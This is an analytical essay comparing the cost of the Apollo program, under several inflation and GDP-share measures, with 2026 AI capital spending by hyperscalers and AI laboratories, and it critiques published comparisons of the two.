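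Some people attribute NASA's entire 4.4% share of federal spending to Apollo. Moon Hoax Debunked makes the opposite mistake and gives Apollo's 2.2% as NASA's peak, citing Stine as one of its sources. Stine's report gives NASA's total funding in 1966 as $4.5 billion, but that amount covers only the Research and Development account. Dividing it by federal outlays would put NASA's share at 3.4%, which is too low.

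The 4.4% matches the U.S. Government Printing Office's dollar figures for fiscal 1966, when NASA spent $5,933 million and the government as a whole spent $134,532 million.

Stine calculated her percentages from Orloff's table for Apollo, despite its faults, and the White House budget office's historical tables for outlays and GDP. The older NASA table behind Orloff's lists $2,967 million for Apollo in fiscal 1966, which is 2.2% of that year's federal outlays of $134,532 million. The edition of the budget tables just before the one she used, govinfo's *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2008, Historical Tables*, lists GDP for fiscal 1966 as $752.9 billion. Apollo's share of that is 0.39%, which rounds to her 0.4%.

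The $2,967 million is probably the amount Congress authorized for Apollo that year, not the amount NASA committed. It matches, to the nearest thousand dollars, the figure in U.S. Congress' *National Aeronautics and Space Administration Authorization Act of 1966* (1965), which became law three days before the fiscal year began. An authorization allows money to be appropriated up to a limit, so it comes even earlier in the process than an appropriation. Dreier's figure for direct costs that year is $26 million lower. The difference is too small to change Stine's rounded percentages, but including the indirect costs she left out does change one of them.

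The table below recomputes the shares for fiscal 1966 using a GDP of $780.5 billion, a later and higher estimate from The American Presidency Project's *federal budget receipts and outlays*.

| What is counted | Amount ($ million) | Share of federal outlays | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of NASA | 5,933 | 4.4% | 0.76% |
| Apollo, Stine's source | 2,967 | 2.2% | 0.38% |
| Apollo, Dreier's direct costs | 2,941 | 2.2% | 0.38% |
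| Apollo, Dreier's direct and indirect costs | 3,334 | 2.5% | 0.43% |

With the fuller costs, Apollo took about 2.5% of federal outlays in 1966, and its share of GDP still rounds to 0.4%. Adding the $242 million that Congress authorized for Gemini that year would bring the share of outlays to about 2.7%. The lunar effort's share was below 4.4% under any reasonable definition, because NASA was also paying for aeronautics, science satellites and planetary probes.

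Apollo's shares of federal outlays and GDP peaked before 1966. The program accounted for 2.7% of outlays in both 1964 and 1965, and for 0.48% of GDP in fiscal 1964. The economy and the government were both growing quickly, so a program with level spending took a smaller share each year. Between 1966 and 1967, Apollo's obligations rose slightly, but its share of outlays fell from 2.5% to 2.1% as military spending alone grew by $13 billion.

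These percentages are approximate because they divide Apollo's commitments by total federal payments (or, for GDP, by total production). The mismatch matters most in the years of rapid growth, when NASA was signing contracts faster than it was paying the bills, so the 0.48% for 1964 probably overstates what Apollo took from the economy that year. The peak was probably between 0.4% and 0.5% of GDP. Apollo's share averaged 0.23% over the fourteen fiscal years, which would explain the 0.2% in the *Wall Street Journal*'s comparison with AI.

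Only the GDP share has a direct counterpart for AI, because companies rather than the Treasury are paying for most of it.

### What a rising or falling budget can show

Apollo's obligations were about $2 billion in both fiscal 1963 and fiscal 1970. They had more than doubled from the previous year in 1963, six years before the landing, and were falling in 1970, when NASA had already been to the Moon.

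The direction of Apollo's spending would not have helped much in judging how close the program was to success. Spending grew fastest at the beginning, around 1962, when NASA was furthest from its goal and had not finished designing most of the hardware. It fell in the last two years before Apollo 11 flew in 1969, when NASA was closest to succeeding.

In principle, the Rayleigh curve can predict a program's final cost from its spending peak, because the amount spent by then should be 39% of the total. But the peak is hard to recognize at the time. Apollo's obligations rose by less than 1% between fiscal 1964 and fiscal 1965, and an analyst in 1965 could easily have concluded that the peak fell between the two years. NASA had committed $6.4 billion by that point, which implies a final cost of about $16 billion, 37% too low. Placing the peak in the middle of fiscal 1966 gives about $29 billion,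 only 11% too high, but nobody could have been confident of that date until spending had clearly fallen. A correct cost forecast would still not have predicted the date of the landing, because the curve does not account for whether the rocket works.

The level of spending may be more informative than its year-to-year change. Congress kept paying more than $3 billion a year for five years, and it presumably would not have done so if the engineers had lost confidence in the project. Apollo is at least consistent with the argument that informed people's funding choices are evidence of a project's prospects. But the level of spending gives little indication of when the landing would happen, since it stayed above $3 billion a year from five years before the landing until one year before it.

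AI capital spending was still rising in 2026, judging by Thompson's and Lightsource's figures. A downturn, or the lack of one, would be a poor indicator of how close AGI is. Apollo had one customer and a fixed list of flights, so its costs had to fall once the hardware was built. AI companies use data centers to serve paying users as well as to develop models, so their spending could keep rising with the number of users even if they stopped developing new models.

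## Company accounts and national statistics: what counts as AI investment

AI has no equivalent of NASA's budget requests. The figures people compare with Apollo's $25.8 billion come from company accounts, national statistics, tallies of funding rounds and announcements of future spending. They cover periods ranging from one year to eight or more, and some are global while others are limited to the US. Several include the same chips, so their sum means very little.

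### What the largest companies spend

The most quoted figures are for the **hyperscalers**, the companies that run the largest data centers. In late October 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital projects that year, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), an investor's quarterly tally of their accounts. The *Financial Times* put their 2025 spending at about $410 billion, so the expected increase is 76% to 80%.

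The table shows each company's spending guidance (its forecast to investors) in January and October, and what it spent from July to September. The amounts are from Fitzgerald, except Microsoft's quarterly spending, which is from Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026).

| Company | January guidance for 2026 ($ billion) | October guidance for 2026 ($ billion) | Spent July–September ($ billion) |
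|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 78.7 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 51.4 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 170 | 45.2 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 | 34.9 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–740 | 210.2 |

By the end of September the four companies had spent more than $515 billion, about 70% of the year's expected total. To meet their guidance, they would have to spend another $205 billion to $225 billion in the last quarter. That is close to what they spent in the third, so the 2026 figure is fairly safe for a forecast. Microsoft lowered its own forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers had delivered capacity late. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply.

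The figure for 2025 is less settled. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, used company filings to estimate a total of $381 billion for five companies, including $21 billion for Oracle. Their total for the other four is $360 billion, about $50 billion below the *Financial Times*'s. Microsoft probably accounts for most of the gap, because Wachter and Wachter use its fiscal year, which ended in June 2025, and so miss six months in which spending was rising quickly. Their estimate that spending would grow by 98% in 2026 is therefore too high.

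Oracle expected to spend about $65 billion, which would bring the October total for five companies to between $785 billion and $805 billion. *Power without delivery*, by the credit-rating firm Moody's, gives a very similar estimate of nearly $785 billion for 2026, but with a different scope. It includes both Oracle and CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, and excludes all of Amazon except its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS).

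### How much of it is for AI

Amazon's spending on warehouses is the easiest to exclude from AI investment. Fitzgerald attributes $51.1 billion of Amazon's third-quarter spending to AWS, or about 65%, although he writes "over 73%", which doesn't match his own amounts. If the whole year followed that pattern, about $77 billion of Amazon's $220 billion would go to its shops, warehouses and other businesses. This estimate is rough because, as Moody's points out, Amazon doesn't report capital expenditure for AWS.

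Ordinary cloud computing is harder to separate. Hyperscalers rent out machines for websites and databases as well as for AI, and they don't publish the split. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (January 2026), Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga of the Bank of Italy thought conventional services probably still brought in most of the hyperscalers' cloud revenue. A much larger share of new spending goes to AI. Alphabet told investors that the vast majority of its third-quarter capital expenditure went on technical infrastructure to support its investments in AI.

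Subtracting what the companies spent before the boom gives a rough correction. The five companies in Wachter and Wachter's table spent $155 billion in 2022 and $150 billion in 2023, on everything from delivery centers to offices. Subtracting $155 billion from the $755 billion forecast for 2026 leaves $600 billion. The companies' ordinary businesses have presumably grown since 2022, which inflates this estimate, but some of the 2022 spending was already for AI, which lowers it.

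The accounts also cover spending worldwide, so dividing their totals by US GDP overstates the share of the economy that goes to AI investment in the United States. Microsoft said in early 2025 that more than half of the $80 billion it planned for that fiscal year would be spent in the United States. The Bank of Italy economists cite estimates that about half of the world's data-center capacity is American, and Epoch AI uses 70% as the US share of the hyperscalers' spending. Wachter and Wachter put AI investment at 2.4% of GDP in 2026, and acknowledge that they are dividing a global total by a national one. Counting only 70% of that total, in line with Epoch AI's figure, would lower the result to about 1.7% of GDP.

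### What capital expenditure leaves out

Companies can also use data centers without buying them. Meta owns 20% of projects in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41 billion, and it will rent the finished buildings starting in 2028 and 2029. Other investors are funding the remaining 80%, about $33 billion, which doesn't appear in Meta's capital expenditure. Fitzgerald isn't sure whether that figure includes Meta's own 20%.

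Companies also define capital expenditure differently. Under a finance lease, a company rents something for so much of its useful life that accountants treat it as a purchase. Meta includes its repayments on such leases in capital expenditure (EconoTimes, *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending*, 2026), while Alphabet and Oracle report only what they pay for property and equipment. Oracle's figure also omits chips that customers bring with them or pay for in advance.

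Wachter and Wachter also count five smaller builders, xAI, which develops the Grok models, and four "neoclouds" (CoreWeave, Crusoe, IREN and Lambda), which build AI data centers and sell computing to others. Together the five spent about $17 billion in 2024 and $38 billion in 2025. An analyst can add those amounts to the hyperscalers' total without counting the same equipment twice, because a hyperscaler that rents computing from a neocloud books the payment as an operating cost, not as capital expenditure.

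The Apollo and AI figures also differ in timing. Dreier's Apollo figures are obligations, which date from the signing of contracts, while companies record capital expenditure later, when they acquire an asset or pay for it. At the end of September, Alphabet had signed commitments for $924 billion of future purchases, plus $152 billion of leases yet to begin and other obligations. These run over many years and include energy and goods that Alphabet will resell, so the full amount isn't comparable to one year of Apollo obligations. But while commitments are growing quickly, comparing AI capital expenditure with Apollo obligations makes AI look smaller than a consistent method would.

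### What national statistics add

Government statisticians record purchases regardless of which company makes them, so their data can include spending by neoclouds and on leased buildings that the hyperscalers' accounts leave out. But the statistics have no category for AI. Epoch AI constructs one for the United States from spending on computers, buildings and networking equipment.

For computers, it starts with the Bureau of Economic Analysis's figures for business spending on computers and related equipment. It extends the 2015 to 2022 trend in that spending's share of GDP to the present and attributes everything above that trend to AI. For buildings, it uses the Census Bureau's survey of data-center construction.

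Official figures for networking mix data-center equipment with ordinary telephone and office networks, so Epoch AI bases its estimate on the revenue of one supplier, Arista. The market-research firm IDC estimated that Arista had 19% of the world market for data-center Ethernet switches in the third quarter of 2025, and that data centers brought in 91% of its switch revenue. Combined with Arista's published revenue, those shares imply a world market of about $36 billion a year. Epoch AI assigns 70% of that, roughly $25 billion, to the United States and adds an estimate for the rival type of switch that Nvidia sells.

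The method's weak point is its trend line. If companies have been buying more ordinary computers than they used to, the method counts the extra ones as AI spending. It misses some AI spending if companies have cut back on ordinary computers to pay for AI. Epoch AI acknowledges both possibilities, but it also found that computer purchases since mid-2023 have closely followed both imports of AI chips and Nvidia's sales to American customers. I am more wary of the construction data because they cover every kind of data center.

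The Bank of Italy economists use a much broader category, all business investment in information-processing equipment and software. It comes to about 4% of US GDP, but most of it is ordinary software, so it is not a measure of AI investment. They wanted to know how much this broader investment had contributed to economic growth. Purchases of computers and related equipment had risen at annual rates of 104%, 62% and 46% in the first three quarters of 2025, and several commentators had credited AI with most or all of US growth.

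Carpinelli and colleagues found a smaller contribution because GDP counts only what a country produces. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data center, including $60 million for servers assembled in Mexico. Investment rises by $100 million, but statisticians subtract the $60 million of imports, so GDP rises by $40 million. After a similar subtraction, technology investment added about 0.3 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2025, compared with more than 1 point before imports were subtracted. It added 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. On average, it accounted for about a fifth of growth over the nine months.

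That adjustment is appropriate for measuring American production, but it shouldn't be used to measure the AI effort, because an imported server trains a model as well as a domestic one. For that purpose, the cost of the data center in the example is still $100 million.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) puts global data-center investment in 2025 at $565 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). This figure covers companies and countries that the hyperscalers' accounts leave out, but it also includes data centers that have little to do with AI.

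### Funding rounds and promises

Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics, reports $1.6 trillion of corporate investment in AI from 2013 to 2024. That total includes acquisitions and funding rounds. When one company buys another for $10 billion, the money goes to the sellers, who can spend it on anything, so the purchase doesn't in itself pay for any research or chips.

A laboratory may not spend the money from a funding round for years. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion in cash. Its operating costs were about $17 billion in the first half of 2026, and its revenue covered nearly all of them. Adding up its funding rounds would therefore have given a very poor estimate of its spending.

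Pledges such as Stargate's $500 billion are even further from actual spending, and whatever Oracle spends on Stargate will appear in Oracle's own capital expenditure. Signed contracts are firmer, but their totals are hard to establish. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on computing over a decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. A month later, MarketWatch put the company's arrangements at up to $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) explains that MarketWatch combined firm commitments with potential spending on different terms. Anthropic's public filing redacts the total.

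### What the $10.3 trillion covers

The biggest estimate is $10.3 trillion of investment in American data centers from 2025 to 2032, including their computing equipment and power supply. Most of this spending has yet to happen. The projection is from *Financing the AI Buildout*, a paper by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, for a September 2026 conference at the Brookings Institution.

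One calculation begins with the cost of a campus that draws 200 megawatts, about as much electricity as 170,000 average American households use. The building costs $2.2 billion, the extra power infrastructure $0.4 billion and the computing equipment $5.6 billion. The total is $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per gigawatt (1,000 megawatts).

In his central scenario, companies bring 182.8 gigawatts of capacity into operation by 2032 and another 117.2 gigawatts later, while projects totaling 226.9 gigawatts are never completed, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026). At $41 billion per gigawatt, the capacity that opens by 2032 would cost $7.5 trillion. Builders would spend the other $2.8 trillion or so by 2032 on projects they finish afterward.

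Some reports instead give $8.2 trillion, the figure in the draft that Van Nieuwerburgh circulated in March. He calculated it by multiplying the same $41 billion per gigawatt by 200 gigawatts of announced and planned capacity. The September version assumes slightly less finished capacity by 2032, but its total is higher because it includes work on the later projects.

Either total depends on a very large expansion of data-center capacity. The country has about 57 gigawatts installed, according to CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*, so adding 183 would more than quadruple it. Spending would also have to keep rising. The five largest companies spent about $0.4 trillion in 2025 and should spend about $0.8 trillion in 2026, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1.1 trillion for 2027. Even if all of that, about $2.3 trillion, went to American data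 centers, spending would have to average $1.6 trillion a year over the remaining five years to reach $10.3 trillion.

The IEA is much more cautious. It expects another $4 trillion of data-center investment worldwide by 2030, or about $0.8 trillion a year if that means the five years from 2026. That is hardly more than the four hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026 alone. The agency points to slow grid connections and shortages of memory chips, advanced chip packaging and power equipment. The two projections cover different years, but that doesn't fully explain such a large gap.

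Van Nieuwerburgh also prices all of the new capacity as if it were in AI campuses. The consulting firm McKinsey projects that the world will need $5.2 trillion for AI data centers and their power by 2030, and another $1.5 trillion for traditional computing, according to CoStar.

### One chip in several totals

The same AI chip can be counted in most of these measures. The Bank of Italy economists estimate that a rack of 72 chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the land, building and cooling, or roughly $60,000 per chip. A cloud company could invest $60,000 in a laboratory, which could then use the money to rent a chip from the same company.

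| What happens | Where it appears | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company buys shares in the laboratory | Totals of corporate investment and funding rounds | $60,000 |
| The laboratory signs a contract to rent computing | Totals of computing commitments | $60,000 |
| The cloud company buys and installs the chip | Capital expenditure, national accounts, and projections such as Van Nieuwerburgh's | $60,000 |
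| The laboratory trains a model on the chip | The laboratory's computing costs, and research investment in the national accounts | $60,000 |

The four rows add up to $240,000 of AI investment, but the cloud company paid only $60,000 to chip makers and builders. The money it gave the laboratory came back as rent.

The national accounts deliberately include both the chip and the training run, because GDP is meant to include both making a machine and using it. Carpinelli and colleagues give the example of OpenAI training a model on Amazon's cloud, which statisticians treat as investment in intellectual property. To calculate the cost of the AI effort, though, an analyst has to choose between the price of the chip and the rent paid to use it, because the cloud company recovers the price through the rent.

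Rental contracts can exceed the cost of the equipment they cover. Carpinelli and colleagues found advertised rents of $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year for a rack that costs $4.5 million to install. Large laboratories presumably negotiate lower prices, but a contract lasting several years could still total several times the hardware's cost.

Arrangements like this are common. Microsoft invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023 and built OpenAI's models into its cloud service. Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and sell it computing power (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, 2026). Adding Anthropic's commitments to Amazon's and Google's capital expenditure would therefore count many of the same chips twice.

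### Research and training, apart from serving users

Apollo's budget covered both developing the means to reach the Moon and going there. The closest counterpart in AI is what the laboratories spend on research, experiments and training new models. Capital expenditure figures can't isolate this spending, because the same chips also run models for customers. The laboratories' own accounts are more helpful.

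Anthropic published its accounts on October 26, 2026, in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. The split below comes from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), which combined figures from the filing with its own estimates.

| Anthropic's spending on computing | First half of 2025 ($ billion) | First half of 2026 ($ billion) |
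|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Free access to Claude, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 |
| Total | 2.33 | 8.95 |

At least 66% of Anthropic's computing spending in 2026 went on development in this broad sense, up from at least 51% a year earlier. Customers' share of its computing fell even though its revenue grew fourteenfold over that time.

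The development figure is uncertain, partly because it includes Anthropic's own use of Claude, some of which may be office work unrelated to research. Anthropic runs its computers as a single pool and doesn't disclose how it decides the split between development and serving customers. It also says customers wanted more computing than it could supply, so their share might have been higher if it had had more chips.

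Anthropic would spend about $12 billion on development computing in 2026 if it continued at its first-half pace. The true figure is probably higher, because its computing costs in the second quarter were four times what they had been a year earlier. The estimate does not include research salaries.

No comparable split exists for the rest of the industry. Google and Meta don't publish separate accounts for their AI research, and OpenAI has filed its registration statement confidentially. If OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each spent as much as Anthropic on development computing, the five companies together would spend about $60 billion a year. If all five spent twice Anthropic's current amount, the total would be about $120 billion. These figures illustrate scale, and the real total could fall outside this range. For example, OpenAI has far more free users than Anthropic, so it may well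 devote a larger share of its computing to serving people.

The hyperscalers' $720 billion to $740 billion includes what they build for thousands of cloud customers and for their own search engines, shops and social networks. Much of the equipment they bought in 2026 will also stay in use for years, and Alphabet expects its servers to last about six. Applying Anthropic's two-thirds to the total, which gives nearly $500 billion, is therefore not a sound way to estimate what they are spending on developing AI.

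Anthropic's development spending could soon be much larger. Tom's Hardware estimates that its five biggest computing deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. If two-thirds of that went to development, Anthropic alone would spend nearly $70 billion a year on development, compared with roughly $42 billion for Apollo in its peak year, adjusted for inflation. Anthropic's ability to pay for the deals depends on revenue it has not yet earned.

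## Price indices and GDP shares: putting the two on one scale

Apollo cost $25.8 billion, which is equivalent to about $190 billion today when adjusted with a price index and about $1 trillion when scaled to the same share of GDP. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital projects in 2026. That single year of AI spending would exceed the whole cost of Apollo by the first measure but not by the second.

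### Four ways to restate an old cost

The **consumer price index** (CPI) tracks the prices of food, housing, clothing and other things an average household buys. Multiplying Apollo's cost by the rise in the CPI expresses that cost as household purchases at today's prices. The **GDP price index**, also called the GDP deflator, covers everything the economy produces, including machinery, buildings and government services. Officer and Williamson, in *Explaining the Measures of Worth*, prefer it to the CPI for government projects. A government that forgoes such a project can spend the money on many things households don't buy.

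NASA has its own index, the New Start Index, for estimating the cost of new missions and restating the cost of old ones. It is 83% labor (mostly the pay of scientific and technical professionals), 12% materials and 5% everything else, according to NASA (2022). White House guidance recommends the GDP price index for general use, but NASA thinks its own index better matches what its projects buy. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, supports that reasoning. GAO's *Selecting the Proper Indexes* tells cost estimators to pick the index whose contents best match the program, and warns that the CPI would be a poor guide to inflation in the cost of a fighter aircraft.

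The last method multiplies the program's share of GDP in each year by today's GDP, without adjusting for prices. The result is a **GDP-equivalent cost**, which is what the program would cost now if it took the same share of the economy.

Officer and Williamson use the Empire State Building, which cost $41 million in 1931, to show how far the methods can diverge. That cost was equivalent in 2011 to $507 million using the GDP price index, $606 million using the CPI, $2.15 billion using the pay of production workers, and $8.09 billion as a share of GDP. The price indices give the lowest results because they rise only with prices. Pay usually also rises as workers become more productive, and the GDP share gives the highest result because GDP rises with prices, productivity and the number of workers.

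### From $98 billion to $309 billion

Two of the best-documented estimates of Apollo's cost differ by more than a factor of three. Stine gives $98 billion in 2008 dollars, and Dreier gives $309 billion in 2025 dollars. They started from different costs and used different indices to convert them to the prices of different years.

Stine started from the incomplete figure of $19.4 billion and multiplied it by about five. She says she used the GDP price index for the other programs in her report, and a multiplier of five is consistent with that index for Apollo too. Dreier started from $25.8 billion and multiplied it by twelve, using NASA's index. The table changes one factor at a time, and its third row assumes that the GDP price index rose by a little under half between 2008 and 2025.

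| Step | Apollo's cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Stine's figure, in 2008 dollars | 98 |
| Replace $19.4 billion with the full $25.8 billion | 130 |
| Move from 2008 to 2025 prices, still with the GDP price index | about 190 |
| Switch to NASA's index | 309 |

The fuller count of costs adds $32 billion and seventeen years of inflation add about $60 billion. Changing the index adds nearly $120 billion, more than the other two together. Using the CPI on Dreier's yearly figures gives roughly $250 billion, about halfway between the results for the GDP price index and NASA's. (The GDP price index rises more slowly than the CPI partly because it includes business equipment such as computers, which became cheaper for decades.)

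An older official conversion also gave a higher result than Stine's. Moon Hoax Debunked reports that in 2004 the Congressional Budget Office put NASA's total of $25.4 billion at roughly $170 billion in 2005 dollars. Its multiplier was 6.7, compared with Stine's five, even though she converted to the prices of a later year. The budget office evidently used an index that rises faster than the GDP price index.

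Any such figure also needs a date. When The Planetary Society (2019) announced Dreier's results, it gave Apollo's cost as $264 billion. The same spending is now $309 billion, although nobody has spent another dollar on Apollo. (A note under the society's current table still refers to 2020 dollars. Dreier's spreadsheet has $298 billion in 2024 dollars, so the heading, which says 2025, is almost certainly right.)

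Dreier's yearly accounts made the conversion more precise because they let him adjust each year's spending separately. NASA spent $864 million on the Saturn I, mostly early in the program, and The Planetary Society converts this to $13 billion, or 15 times as much. The multiplier is only about 10 for development and operations, where spending peaked in 1968. Someone who had only the $25.8 billion total would have to treat it as a single year's spending, and the result could be anywhere from about $270 billion to nearly $390 billion, depending on the year chosen.

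### Apollo at the scale of today's economy

Dreier also calculated a GDP-equivalent cost for Apollo of $655 billion, or $717 billion with Project Gemini and the robotic probes. According to his spreadsheet, these amounts would have taken the same share of the economy in 2020 as the original spending did, so they are too low for a comparison with spending in 2026.

US GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020. For 2026 it should be about $32 trillion, judging by the *Wall Street Journal*'s calculation that $670 billion would be 2.1% of it. Rescaling is then simple:

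$655 billion × (32 ÷ 21) ≈ $1.0 trillion

As a check, adding up Apollo's yearly budgets as shares of GDP also gives just over $1 trillion at the 2026 level of GDP. The program took an average of 0.23% of GDP over fourteen fiscal years, which adds up to about 3.2% of one year's GDP. Including Gemini and the probes raises the total to about $1.1 trillion.

The four companies' expected capital expenditure for 2026 is therefore more than twice Apollo's inflation-adjusted cost, but only about three quarters of its GDP-equivalent cost. At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of the fourteen-year program every five months by NASA's index, as Lightsource calculated, or every 16 months by share of GDP. Their combined spending in 2025 and 2026 would exceed even the GDP-equivalent cost.

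Comparing one year of AI spending with one year of Apollo avoids the mismatch in duration. Apollo cost roughly $42 billion in its peak year, adjusted for inflation, according to Dreier, so the four companies are spending 17 or 18 times as much. In fiscal 1966 Apollo spending was 0.43% of GDP, and the same share of GDP in 2026 would be $137 billion. By that measure the companies are spending a little over five times as much.

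The first ratio is larger because GDP rose about 41-fold between fiscal 1966 and 2026, while NASA's price index rose 12- or 13-fold. Both ratios are correct. The four companies are spending 17 or 18 times what Apollo spent in its peak year, adjusted to today's prices, but the economy could now afford about three times as many Apollos as it could in 1966.

Spending on US data center construction, excluding the chips and other electronics inside, had passed an annual pace of $42 billion by early 2026, according to *America's $1T AI Gamble* (2026), from the economics newsletter Apricitas. The entire Moon program cost that much in its peak year.

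The five-to-one ratio overstates AI's lead because the companies spend worldwide. If 70% of the money stays in the United States, as Epoch AI assumes, their American spending is 1.6% of GDP. That is 3.7 times Apollo's share in 1966 and 3.3 times its share in fiscal 1964, which was about 0.48%.

Apollo's figures count signed contracts and capital expenditure does not, so comparing them on the same basis would raise the AI total. Nine large technology companies have about $3 trillion of future commitments, mostly tied to AI, according to a *Wall Street Journal* analysis cited in Axios' *America's capital crunch* (2026). That is three times Apollo's GDP-equivalent cost, though the companies will pay it over many years.

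### Counting only the development of AI

A narrower comparison counts only what the leading laboratories spend on developing AI. At the pace of early 2026, Anthropic spends about $12 billion a year on computing for this work. That is less than a third of Apollo's peak-year cost in today's prices. As a share of GDP, it is about 9% of Apollo's peak-year level.

The table compares one year of AI spending with each measure of Apollo's cost. For the five leading laboratories together, it uses the illustrative range of $60 billion to $120 billion extrapolated from Anthropic's accounts.

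| Measure of Apollo | Apollo's cost ($ billion) | Four companies' 2026 capex, as a multiple of Apollo | Five laboratories' development computing, as a multiple of Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole program, NASA's index | 309 | 2.3–2.4 | 0.2–0.4 |
| Whole program, share of GDP | about 1,000 | 0.7 | 0.06–0.12 |
| Peak year, NASA's index | 42 | 17–18 | 1.4–2.9 |
| Peak year, share of GDP | 137 | 5.3–5.4 | 0.4–0.9 |

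AI development spending exceeds Apollo's only when a single year of it is compared with Apollo's peak year, adjusted using NASA's price index. As a share of GDP, it is probably still below Apollo's peak. Sekhon's claim that the AI buildout has "dwarfed" Apollo is right, at least for annual spending, but the same claim about development spending would be wrong or at best unproven.

The narrower comparison is not right for every purpose, because customers' payments fund part of the research, and Apollo's total also includes flights that repeated what Apollo 11 had achieved. But people who predict AGI from the size of AI spending are relying on spending that advances the technology, and the third column of the table includes a lot of spending that does not.

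### How the published comparisons hold up

Writers who compare AI with Apollo often combine figures that are defined differently. In August 2025 the economist Brad DeLong expected the same four companies to spend $400 billion on data centers in 2026, a forecast that turned out to be far too low. DeLong (2025), in *I Badly Want a Map to the Likely Consequences*, described this spending as "rivaling" the interstate highways or Apollo. The word was fair for Apollo, because $400 billion exceeds the program's inflation-adjusted cost and equals 40% of its GDP-equivalent cost.

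The best-known comparison, by Meghan Bobrowsky and colleagues in the *Wall Street Journal*, ranks AI above the railroad expansion of the 1850s, Apollo and the interstate highways, and below only the Louisiana Purchase of 1803, according to the article's opening as reproduced by the blogger Low (2026). El Diario Web lists the shares of GDP behind this ranking as 3% for the Louisiana Purchase, 2.1% for AI in 2026, 2% for the railroads, 0.4% for the highways and 0.2% for Apollo.

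The *Journal*'s 0.2% is apparently Apollo's average over fourteen years, including some when NASA spent very little on the program, while its AI figure is for the biggest year so far. Using Apollo's peak of 0.4% instead would halve AI's apparent lead but wouldn't change the ranking.

Comparing AI's average with Apollo's would be consistent, but AI has no finished program to average. The Louisiana Purchase is also an odd item in the list, because the United States paid France for existing land and the price does not measure how much American work went into anything.

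*AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says* (Roeloffs, 2026) reports an estimate by the research firm TS Lombard that the United States will account for more than 80% of $800 billion in global AI spending. That is at least $640 billion, or 2% of GDP. This estimate counts American spending, whereas the *Journal* counted the four companies' spending worldwide. The article puts peak Apollo-era space spending at about 0.4% of GDP but does not credit that figure to TS Lombard.

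The article's five-to-one ratio compares peak-year spending with current spending. Its figure of 0.4% of GDP is correct for Apollo, but the wording is slightly off because it presents this as the whole space program's share. NASA's total spending was 0.76% of GDP in fiscal 1966.

The investor Tomasz Tunguz seems to have made the opposite mistake, counting all of NASA's spending as Apollo's. In *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, he gives Apollo's spending in 1966 as $59 billion in 2025 dollars, or 0.7% of GDP. He used the CPI, which rose about tenfold between 1966 and 2025, so he must have started from about $5.9 billion. That is NASA's total spending for fiscal 1966, nearly twice Apollo's. Apollo's spending alone would be about $33 billion, or 0.4% of GDP.

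| Source | AI, share of GDP | Apollo | Interstate highways | Telecom boom around 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal*, as given by El Diario Web | 2.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | – |
| Forbes Hrvatska | about 2% | 0.4% | 0.4–0.7% | 1–2% |
| Tunguz | 1.6% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.2% |

Estimates of highway spending as a share of GDP vary even more than those for Apollo. Tunguz's 2.0% for 1964 is five times the *Journal*'s figure. Part of the gap may arise because his figure covers a single year while the *Journal*'s is an average. He may also have included roads outside the interstate system, just as he apparently included NASA's other spending in his Apollo figure.

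Estimates for the railroads also conflict. The historian Liaquat Ahamed, who has written a book about the railroad boom that ended in the crash of 1873, puts private investment in it at 2% to 3% of GDP. In *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, Ahamed (2026) calls the boom the last time private capital went into a new infrastructure technology on that scale. Tunguz puts railroad investment at 6.0% of GDP in 1870. AI investment has already matched the railroads' share of GDP by Ahamed's estimate but is still far below it by Tunguz's.

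Van Nieuwerburgh makes the most ambitious comparison. In his central scenario, spending on AI infrastructure averages 3.63% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. EconoTimes reports that his figures for earlier booms are 2.24% for the railroads from 1870 to 1890 and 1.10% for telecommunications from 1996 to 2003. Unlike the *Journal*, he uses multi-year averages throughout. But most of the years in the AI average are still in the future, and his forecast has already risen considerably. Columbia Business School gives his earlier estimate as 2.8%, which fits the $8.2 trillion total in his March draft. The increase reflects a larger projection, not new evidence about what companies had spent.

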